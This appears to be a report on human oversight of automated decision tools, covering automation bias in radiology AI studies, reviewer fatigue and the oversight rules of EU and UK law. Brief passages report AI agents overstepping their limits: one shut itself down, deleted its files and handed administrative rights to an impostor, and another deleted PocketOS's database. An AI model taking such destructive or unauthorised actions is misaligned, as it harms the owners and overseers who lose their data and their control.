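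The use of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, fits Green's argument. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing, subject to cautionary limits. A judge still decides the sentence, but a warning to treat scores with care doesn't help the judge tell which scores are wrong, and it makes the program easier to defend.

Clerks in the 2021 census checked a machine's work using household records and paper forms, so Green's conclusion is too strong if it means that people can never do this. The objection applies best to reviewers who see little beyond the tool's output, such as an officer asked to approve a Robodebt debt calculated from averaged income. An organisation that wants to rely on reviewers should first find out whether they catch mistakes.

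### Thirty-two thousand scans

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports encouraging evidence for human review. It cites a study of more than 32,000 scans and an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Radiologists overrode the tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine of ten disagreements.

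The figures trace back to a study that one of its researchers, Goldberg-Stein, described to a radiology news site. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* gives 708 disagreements in 32,501 scans, or 2.18%. In that account the radiologist was right in 545 of them, which is 77% rather than nearly 90%. The higher figure matches a DOTmed report, in which chest specialists reviewed every disagreement and sided with the radiologist in 88.7%. The two reports appear to describe different stages of the same study. If so, the radiologists' success rate rose by almost twelve points between the two, which shows how much it depends on who decides the right answer.

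AuntMinnie's percentages also give a rough count of the clots that only the radiologists or only the tool found. In roughly 450 scans, only the radiologists reported a clot, and they were right about 85% of the time. In roughly 250 scans, only the tool reported one, and it was right about 37% of the time. By this count, the radiologists found nearly 400 clots that the tool missed, and the tool found nearly 100 that the radiologists missed. The World Economic Forum mentions only the clots that the tool would have missed.

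The specialists reviewed only the disagreements, which is a more serious problem for anyone worried about automation bias. If the tool misses a clot and the radiologist agrees with it, the specialists never review the scan. A study designed this way can show that people are often right when they overrule a machine, but not how often they should have overruled it and didn't.

Another study of the same disease had the opposite result. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm* covered 3,316 patients, of whom 717 had a clot. The radiologists' reports missed 60 clots and included nine that weren't there, while the software missed 23 and reported two that weren't there. Those counts imply that the software was right in roughly seven of every ten disagreements. Most of the clots that radiologists missed were in the smallest branches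 the study recorded, but the result still shows that "nearly nine times in ten" doesn't hold for experts and machines in general.

### Learning, or giving in

Reviewers also overrule a tool less often as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans as a large American health system introduced a tool that flags clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. *Sociodemographic disparities in diagnostic discordance between radiologists and a commercial AI algorithm* found a similar trend in 29,492 scans, with the odds of a disagreement falling by about 8% each quarter.

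Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or may have slipped into automation bias. The rejection rate can't settle which explanation is right. Suppose, for example, that the tool raises 100 flags a year and the share of false alarms stays the same.

| False alarms per 100 flags | Year one, 30 rejected | Year two, 12 rejected |
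|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 20 real clots rejected | Perhaps no false alarm accepted |
| 30 | Perhaps every rejection correct | At least 18 false alarms accepted |

With 10 false alarms the radiologists have probably got better at spotting them, and with 30 they have certainly got worse, if year one was as good as it could have been. To find out which happened, someone would have to recheck a sample of the flags the radiologists accepted. Follow-up scans are a poor substitute, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days, and a clot that has gone by then may have been real and responded to treatment.

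The averages also hide large differences between people. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the tool's flags while others accepted nearly all of them. If the members of a hospital's access committee differed that much, the answer to the kidney request would depend mainly on who was on duty.

A high rejection rate does not prove that someone is paying attention. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the tool's alerts. Radiologists who hovered over 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the flags, the same share as those who hovered over 45%. The researchers think that some were bypassing the tool while others were checking it closely. Radiologists in the middle, who hovered over 26%, agreed most often, at 91%.

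There is more direct evidence of automation bias, but it is mixed. According to a review cited by the World Economic Forum, wrong advice from a machine raised the number of incorrect human decisions by about a quarter. At that rate, if the hospital's clerks would misjudge 8 in 100 difficult pairs unaided, they would misjudge about 10 when the tool's suggestion was wrong. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 227 radiologists gave too little weight to an AI tool's findings on chest X-rays. For people like them, a general warning to be more suspicious of the tool would be bad advice.

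### Too many requests

Reviewers can develop approval fatigue even if they don't trust the tool. After approving hundreds of harmless requests, they may stop reading them. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent are consistent with this, since experienced users switched off approvals more often than new users did. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and the figures don't separate those who had begun monitoring the whole job instead from those who were tired of approving requests.

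Workload limits how carefully a steward can review each request. If she must rule on 400 requests in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, assuming she takes no breaks. With 40 requests, she has 12 minutes for each.

A heavier workload doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the average radiologist went from about 5 clot scans a month to about 10, but the time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours and patients' death rates hardly changed. The tool may have saved effort by moving urgent scans to the front of the queue. But ten scans a month, even on top of a radiologist's other work, is a much lighter load than hundreds of approvals a day.

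Fatigue is hard to detect because the tool's mistakes are rare. If the tool is wrong about 20 requests in 1,000, a steward who approves all its decisions will be right 98% of the time and have a very short queue, so her record will look excellent to her manager.

### Who takes the blame

When such a steward eventually approves something disastrous, her name is on the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with machines, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the people who built the system or set its rules. Perez mentions a related term, "liability sponge", and legal scholars' warning that designers have a reason to keep a person in the loop even if that person can't do anything useful.

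A World Economic Forum article describes Diana, a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. She questions the model, flags suspect results and corrects them. The article presents her as an example of good governance but doesn't give the details needed to judge whether she is one. She is accountable if she can see the applicant's file, take time over a doubtful case and suspend the model when it keeps making the same error, but if she has only the model's score, a minute per case and a target for approvals, the bank has put her there to take the blame.

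The article also argues that legal penalties make companies invest in good reviewers. It contrasts countries such as Singapore and Vietnam with Australia and New Zealand and calls this a natural experiment, but it gives no results. The argument is plausible, but a company could also respond to a penalty by naming a junior employee to take the blame when something goes wrong.

People should instead be held responsible for what they control. In the hospital, a clerk can fairly be held responsible for ignoring an obvious difference between two patients. If the queue moves too fast for any clerk to read properly, the manager who set the pace should be responsible, and whoever chose the matching thresholds should be responsible for those. Singapore's financial regulator has proposed similar guidelines, which would make boards and senior managers accountable for AI risks in lending and fraud detection.

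### Making review work

The most useful change is probably to send reviewers fewer cases. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argue that some steps don't need a reviewer and that adding one can introduce errors. They would have a person approve a customer's reimbursement but only check periodically on a chatbot that helps people find forms. A hospital could likewise audit a sample of routine access requests later instead of having a person review each one.

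The remaining cases should go to someone with the right expertise, which Dinstein and Kim point out depends on the purpose of the review. A reviewer needs to know the subject to catch factual errors and the rules to meet a legal duty. The kidney request, for example, needs someone who can interpret consent wording.

If a clerk sees "89% match, recommend link" before looking at the records, the tool's suggestion may shape what she notices. She could instead record her own view before seeing the score. Hiding the score at first also makes a second reviewer more useful, because two clerks who have both seen the same wrong suggestion are more likely to make the same mistake.

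Reviewers also need the authority to say no. A proposed right to human review in Malaysia would require reviewers to have both the authority and the competence to overrule the machine, according to the World Economic Forum. The tool must also recognise who has that authority. Perez recounts a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command needs a secure login that is quick enough to use in an emergency.

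People will hesitate to stop a tool if nothing else can do its work. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to maintain a minimum level of service when an AI system is down. For a hospital's matching tool, that could mean a simple manual search for patients who arrive that day, with routine merges left until later. A steward who knows this arrangement works has much less reason to delay stopping the tool. Staff should practise using it, since they may never have had to stop the tool before.

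An organisation can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting test cases among the real ones. A research environment could plant known disclosures, and the hospital might add the records of twins who look like one patient, or a data request whose purpose the consent form clearly excludes. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may help reviewers stay alert. If the queue normally contains 20 errors per 1,000 cases, adding another 20 roughly doubles the number a reviewer could find.

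The software must withdraw each test case after the decision, so that a missed one never merges two real patients or releases real data. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 planted errors has a measured success rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. At five test cases a month, even that estimate takes ten months. The results are therefore better for judging a team than for ranking individuals. If the team's catch rate drops whenever the daily queue passes a certain length, the hospital has good evidence that it should shorten the queue.

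## European Union: the AI Act and data protection law

European Union law sets some of the rules on when a hospital must have a person review a tool's work. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost all computer processing of personal data.

In 2019, after the GDPR but before the AI Act, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of its seven requirements is human agency and oversight. The group said people should be able to make informed choices about AI systems, and it considered the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions central to this. It described oversight by a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or a human "in command", who decides whether to use the system at all. It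 thought it was often neither possible nor desirable for a person to intervene in every decision.

The group also recommended fallback plans, under which a system might ask for a human operator before continuing. The tool itself would then start the referral. However, the Guidelines are voluntary, and Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that such principles leave organisations so much discretion that they may apply them unevenly.

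### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act made part of this advice binding for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI model to estimate which claimants it has overpaid. The official who oversees the model must be able to do the following:

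| Power in Article 14(4) | In the welfare office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Know that the model does badly on seasonal workers |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Check pay records before accepting a high score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 0.8 is a probability |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Assess a claim by hand, or cancel a debt |
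| Intervene, or halt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure | Interrupt the overnight run before letters go out |

The option not to use the system "in any particular situation" is probably the most useful of these in daily work, because it lets the official handle one claimant's case without the model while the office keeps using it for others. Reversing an output is less reliable because, although the office can refund a debt, it can't take back a medical record it has disclosed.

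The stop must halt the system "in a safe state". Perez objects that this does not specify who may stop the system and when, what a safe state is, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. In the welfare office, a safe state would at least mean that no further letters go out and that the log shows which debts the model has already raised.

### When the deployer must suspend the system

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant to the system's purpose. For example, a yearly income total would be hard to defend as input for a fortnightly benefit.

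The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, poses an unacceptable risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Act doesn't separately require suspension at that point, although an incident will often give the deployer reason to suspect a continuing risk.

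This duty to stop the system depends on the deployer being honest about what it knows. An agency that disregarded legal warnings, as the officials behind Robodebt did, could persuade itself that it had no reason to suspend the system. Article 26 also sets no conditions for restarting the system, a gap that Perez found throughout his survey of forty instruments.

### Does the Act require the tool to hold?

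The clearest description of a tool pausing on its own is in the Act's introduction. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* recommends technical measures against harmful behaviour, such as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. A matching tool might pause, for instance, if it suddenly linked ten times as many records as usual.

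Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they don't create duties. Article 15, the binding provision on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows providers to use fail-safe plans but doesn't require them.

The Act comes closest to requiring a hold when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule applies to every match, whether or not the tool is uncertain, but EU or national lawmakers can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

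A provider might still have to build a hold into a particular system. The Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and it requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. A person probably could not effectively oversee an agent as fast as the one at PocketOS unless it waited for approval. But this is an inference from general duties, and a provider could dispute it.

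A recent amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mentions refusal more directly. It bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it lists "refusal training" among the safeguards a provider could use to comply. However, the ban concerns generated images, and the provider can choose other safeguards.

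### Which data tools are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, in a category listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas including employment, credit scoring and public benefits. Few data governance tools clearly fall under either annex.

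| Tool | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI model that helps decide who must repay a benefit | High-risk | Annex III covers granting, reducing, revoking and reclaiming benefits |
| AI tool that finds duplicate benefit applications | Not high-risk | The task is narrow and procedural |
| Hospital's tool for research data requests | Not high-risk | Annex III doesn't list this use |
| Coding agent with access to a company database | Not high-risk | Annex III doesn't list this use |
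| Fixed formula that averages income | Outside the Act | People wrote the whole rule, so it isn't an AI system |

The Act gives detecting duplicate applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. But the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics or behaviour. If the tool also scored each applicant's honesty, it would be high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons, and regulators can ask to see them.

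According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), under the Commission's draft guidelines a system stays in the high-risk class even with a human reviewer if that person can't in fact overturn its output.

The table shows a weakness in regulating by type of system. Neither Robodebt's averaging nor the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would clearly have come under Article 14, although both did serious damage. A tool labelled "not high-risk" may still need a hold.

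### Later dates and a draft standard

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys a system in 2028 should therefore ask when the model was first sold.

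The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding and concern classification rather than the quality of oversight. A final version is expected by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued practical recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) for use until a European standard is ready.

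DIN, the German standards body, published its edition of the European draft of that standard on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers human oversight and has sections on reviewing decisions afterwards, continuous monitoring and intervention triggered by an alert. An alert that passes a case to a person would be a referral if the system waits for the answer. The draft also has a section on cases where a person can't technically intervene in real time, the problem PocketOS faced.

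### What counts as effective?

Article 14 does not define effective oversight. Constantino's *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal* (2022) criticised the draft article for placing little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities. The final Act partly addresses this criticism by requiring overseers to have competence, training and authority, but it doesn't specify how many errors a competent overseer should catch.

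A regulator can see whether a company assigned and trained an overseer but can't easily see whether that person would notice a mistake. Bauer, who makes this point, runs a compliance firm and so has an interest in the problem. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Many systems also rely on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues warn that a provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs from that company, which makes oversight harder for the deployer. For example, a welfare officer can't be expected to know where a model is weak if the firm that sold the system doesn't know.

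The usual reply is that no single standard could suit every system. Article 14 ties oversight to risk, autonomy and context. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* develops this view with criteria for adjusting oversight and other controls in proportion to the risk in different scenarios. For example, a rule requiring reviewers to spend ten minutes on each case would waste time on duplicate applications and might require too little for a disputed debt.

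This is a good argument against one fixed threshold, but each organisation could still set a standard for its own use and test itself against it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist may be enough for the duplicate finder. For the overpayment model, the office should plant errors among real cases and set a minimum share that reviewers must catch at their normal pace. DIN's draft includes sections on reaction times, overload and testing for automation bias, so European standards may well move towards this kind of testing.

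### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR applies whether or not a tool uses AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

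Outside these exceptions, a person must review the software's decision before it takes effect. This is the closest EU law comes to a general requirement that tools pause for human approval. It covers a whole class of decisions, so the tool doesn't have to detect its own uncertainty. A token signature isn't enough; in their guidance, European data protection regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

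Article 22 would probably have covered Robodebt if an EU agency had run it, because the system raised a debt whenever a person didn't reply. The agency would then have needed a law that authorised the automation and protected the people affected, although a parliament could still have authorised a bad formula.

The Court of Justice of the EU extended the article's reach on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

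The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't refused the loan, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to welfare offices. Adding an official after the score doesn't help if the official almost always follows it. The Court set no percentage, however, and a high rate of agreement may mean that the scores are good. An office that wants to show that its officials really decide should record their views before they see the score, and keep examples of scores they rejected.

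One official may have to satisfy both laws by deciding the individual case under Article 22 of the GDPR and watching for faults in the whole system under Article 14 of the AI Act. Baum and Laux treat this double role as a design problem. An official who has approved 200 scores in a morning may struggle to notice that the model has started to misjudge seasonal workers, so a colleague should review the overall pattern of scores.

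### Amendments to the GDPR

The AI Omnibus does not change these GDPR rights, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate package that would. It would reword Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier to automate loan decisions, for example, though applicants could still ask for a person to intervene. The proposal left Articles 18 and 36 and the time limit in Article 12(3) unchanged. The UK has already replaced its own version of Article 22.

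### Freezing data and asking the regulator

Article 18 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to restrict the use of their data. Suppose a patient finds an allergy in her file that she has never had and suspects that the hospital merged her records with someone else's. If she asks for a restriction, the hospital may store the disputed data while it checks, but may use them only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction.

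People can also ask an organisation to restrict processing if the processing is unlawful but they don't want the data deleted, if the organisation no longer needs the data but they need it for a legal claim, or while the organisation considers their objection to the processing.

In effect, the patient rather than the tool starts a suspension. To enforce it, the hospital should mark the disputed entry and have its export tool refuse to include marked data in research files. If the hospital has already sent the entry to a research team, it must normally tell the team about the restriction.

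Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess the privacy risks of a new kind of processing if they are likely to be high. If the assessment shows that a high risk remains despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection regulator before the processing begins. The referral must include the assessment, the purposes and methods of the processing, the safeguards and a description of who is responsible for what.

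If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, plus another six if the case is complex. It can suspend these deadlines while it waits for information, and it can ban the processing. Even if it doesn't respond, it can still intervene later, so its silence doesn't mean approval.

This referral is well designed because the regulator has real authority and gets the information it needs. But the organisation judges whether the remaining risk is high, so a hospital that is too optimistic about its safeguards can fail to refer a high-risk case.

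### When waiting breaks the law

A hold can protect one person's data while violating another's rights. Suppose a former volunteer asks the hospital on 10 March to erase her details from a list of people willing to join studies. The deletion tool finds two entries with her name and birth date. It can't determine which is hers, so it refers the request to a clerk.

Under Article 12(3), the hospital must tell her without undue delay, and by 10 April at the latest, what it has done about her request. It can extend the deadline by two months, to 10 June, if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must tell her and give reasons by 10 April. If the request sits unopened in a queue for seven weeks, the hospital has broken the law, even though the tool was right to refer the request to a person. Breaches of people's rights carry the GDPR's higher band of fines, up to €20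 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

No automatic outcome at the deadline solves this. If the tool deletes both entries, it may erase a stranger's details. If it refuses the request, the hospital must explain why and tell the volunteer how to complain or go to court, and a clerk's lack of time is not a valid ground for keeping her data. A standard 60-day delay, like OCHA's for backups, would also be hard to defend for erasure requests.

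The referral should therefore carry the date the request arrived, not the date it entered the queue. The clerk can ask the volunteer for an address or another detail to confirm which entry is hers, as the GDPR allows when there is reasonable doubt about identity. If nobody has opened the case after, say, ten days, the tool should pass it to a manager with the authority to decide it and enough time left to do so.

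## United Kingdom: principles, public-sector guidance and the 2025 data law

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act. In a 2023 white paper, the government instead gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Safety is a reason for a tool to pause when it behaves unexpectedly, and accountability means that somebody must answer for the cases it refers. Contestability helps only after a decision, when the person affected challenges it. The principles have no legal force of their own. The binding rules on automated decisions are in data protection law, which Parliament loosened in 2025.

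### What public bodies should do

The AI Playbook for the UK Government, published in 2025, tells civil servants to keep meaningful human control of AI at the right stages. The government's more detailed *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) covers any public-sector project that uses data or algorithmic tools, so it would apply to an averaging formula like Robodebt's, which the AI Act probably wouldn't cover.

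Under the framework, teams should avoid fully automating decisions that could significantly affect people, "making sure a person makes the final decision in these cases". Each project must have a senior responsible owner and each dataset a named owner, both with the expertise and authority to make changes. A tool can therefore refer cases to someone suitable.

Teams should also "build in ways for the system to slow down or stop" if it behaves unusually. The wording doesn't make clear whether the system or a person acts, so this could be a hold or a stop. A team that can't make a system safe enough shouldn't use it. The framework sets no time limit for referrals and no rule for restarting a system, so each department has to write its own.

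According to the framework, nobody can check every chatbot reply, so the team should weigh the possible harm against the benefits. It might also give users easy access to a human agent when the chatbot can't help.

Most of this is advice, but central departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools under a national transparency standard. The government also recommends the standard to councils.

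### What the 2025 Act changed

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 22, which barred solely automated decisions with serious effects outside a few exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026) that the new articles don't apply to earlier decisions. The data protection regulator, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

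An organisation may now generally let software alone make a significant decision, meaning one that has a legal effect on a person or affects them to a similar degree. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

Two restrictions remain. An organisation can automate a significant decision that uses sensitive data, such as health records, only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and a contract or law provides for the decision. It also can't automate a significant decision if its legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest". This is a purpose the law has approved in advance, so the organisation doesn't have to weigh the effect on the people concerned.

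The restriction on sensitive data matters most to a hospital. *What is ADM?* (2026), published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as the regulator was then called, gives the example of automated decision-making (ADM) software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. Because the software uses medical histories, a hospital that couldn't meet one of the conditions would need a member of staff to take a meaningful part in each decision.

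### When a person's involvement counts

These rules apply only if no person had a meaningful part in the decision. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, except that organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can decide whether a particular kind of involvement counts by making regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. They could rule out token reviews or let weaker forms of review count.

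According to the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer must check every decision before the organisation applies it, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement, but a manager who looks at the attendance data before warning an employee flagged as late is meaningfully involved.

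The guidance was still not final in mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May. On 30 September a new Information Commission took over the regulator's work, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission still uses the initials ICO, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

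The final version should clarify when applying a preset rule counts as a decision. In the draft, the ICO writes that a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, "not just applying a rule that a human has already set", and gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards its system will accept. A welfare agency could use this to argue that applying an averaging formula like Robodebt's involves no decision, because officials wrote the rule.

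The ICO probably doesn't intend that. It lists tax liabilities and penalties among decisions with legal effects, and it warned in earlier guidance that even simple "if-then" rules about eligibility could produce automated decisions. The Act contains no exception for simple rules.

### A benefit claim flagged as a duplicate

Suppose twin sisters, Jane and Joan, rent separate rooms in the same house. Joan already gets help with her rent from the council, and Jane is entitled to it too. When Jane applies, the council's tool matches her surname, first initial, birth date and address to Joan's and flags her claim as a duplicate.

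| What happens after the flag | Must a person act before the decision takes effect? | Who sets off the human review? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer compares both files and decides | The council has chosen this, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply | The tool |
| An officer approves every flag without reading it | No, but the law treats the refusal as automated | Jane |
| The tool refuses the claim | No, unless one of the two restrictions applies | Jane |
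| The tool freezes the claim until an officer looks | No, but the freeze may itself be a significant decision | The tool, and Jane if she challenges the freeze |

If the tool refuses the claim, the council must explain the decision to Jane and tell her how to challenge it. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the explanation should cover the factors that led to this decision. A general notice about how the system works isn't enough. Once Jane learns that the tool matched her with Joan, she can send both birth certificates. The reviewer should consider this evidence as well as the original data, and must be able to reverse the refusal.

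The ICO separates human *involvement*, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human *intervention*, which comes afterwards at the person's request. If Jane asks for intervention, the council has the same time limit as for an erasure request, which is one month, or up to three if the case is complex. A case about a pair of twins would hardly count as complex. Even one month is a long time if her rent is due, and Articles 22A to 22D don't require the council to pay her while she waits.

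Freezing the claim isn't necessarily kinder. The ICO says that freezing a customer's bank account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant decision because they can't reach their money. Jane could lose the room if her claim is frozen, whereas locking a hospital's research records while a committee deliberates mostly inconveniences the analyst. The council should therefore give an officer only a few days to decide. If the council can't tell which claimants a delay would seriously affect, the ICO recommends applying the safeguards to everyone.

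Jane might also never see the letter. If only 40% of people responded, as in Robodebt's pilots, officers would review 40 of every 100 refusals and the other 60 would stand. If officers reversed 30 of the 40 they reviewed, many of the other 60 would probably be wrong too, even though people with strong cases are more likely to complain.

The ICO recommends monitoring reversals because frequent ones may point to a fault in the system. But Articles 22A to 22D don't require the council to reopen the other 60 cases. Spot checks wouldn't satisfy the rules on involvement or intervention, but they could find mistakes in cases where nobody replied.

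The council would do better to follow the ethics framework and have an officer decide every flagged claim. It could still approve clear claims automatically. Those approvals would also be significant decisions, so the safeguards would apply, but few people would need them.

### Before or after

The argument for the new law is that software can decide faster and more consistently than people, using criteria that an organisation can audit and improve. In its draft guidance, the ICO adds that automation helps small companies grow. A strict rule can also lead to token human reviews. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Where reviews are token, a real right to challenge a decision may protect people better than human sign-off beforehand.

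The objection to the new law is that it puts the burden on the person affected. The ICO warns that people in financial difficulty and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. Many benefit claimants are in that position. The ICO also warns that errors in automated processes can quickly affect large numbers of people.

The rights people have after a decision also depend on enforcement. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (June 2026) reported that critics had accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and were threatening legal action. The accusation concerns data protection complaints in general, but a claimant whose council ignores a request for review may have to rely on the same complaints system.

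The change may be smaller for a council than for a private company, because the old Article 22 already allowed automated decisions that the law authorised. Safeguards that apply after a decision can be enough when the organisation can easily reverse it and the person will certainly hear about it and can wait for a correction. Refusing to raise a credit limit may meet those conditions, but refusing help with rent usually doesn't, so a person should decide before that help is refused.

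Parliament wrote a more protective rule for some law enforcement decisions. If telling someone about an automated decision would harm an investigation, the police may withhold the usual safeguards, but only if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The police have to start this review themselves, since the person affected may not know there is anything to challenge. A council could likewise have a person reconsider every refusal that gets no reply within, say, two weeks.

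The rule for the intelligence services is weaker. Their process counts as entirely automated only if it gives no person an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". It apparently would not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

### A code for AI, and perhaps a law

The regulator must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the draft guidance will inform the code. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, as will the regulator when enforcing the law. A council that relied on token reviews would then find it harder to dismiss the regulator's view as mere advice.

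The code may also cover AI agents. On 8 October 2026 the regulator asked for evidence on how organisations manage them, with responses due by 20 November. In the meantime, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. The regulator cites human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging approach, and suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions.

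The regulator accepts that extra approval steps can make agents less convenient but suggests that people may need them to understand what an agent is doing with their data.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill. Such a bill could make the ethics framework's advice binding by requiring a person to decide before a public body refuses a benefit or claims a debt.

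## United States: from a right to a human alternative to rules for federal agencies

In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles for automated systems that affect the public. Under the fifth, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of an automated system, where appropriate, and deal with a person. If the system failed or made a mistake, or if they wanted to contest the result, a person should promptly review the case and correct any error. In sensitive areas such as health and criminal justice, a person should consider any high-risk decision before it took effect. With such rights, someone who received a Robodebt letter could have asked at the start to deal with an officer.

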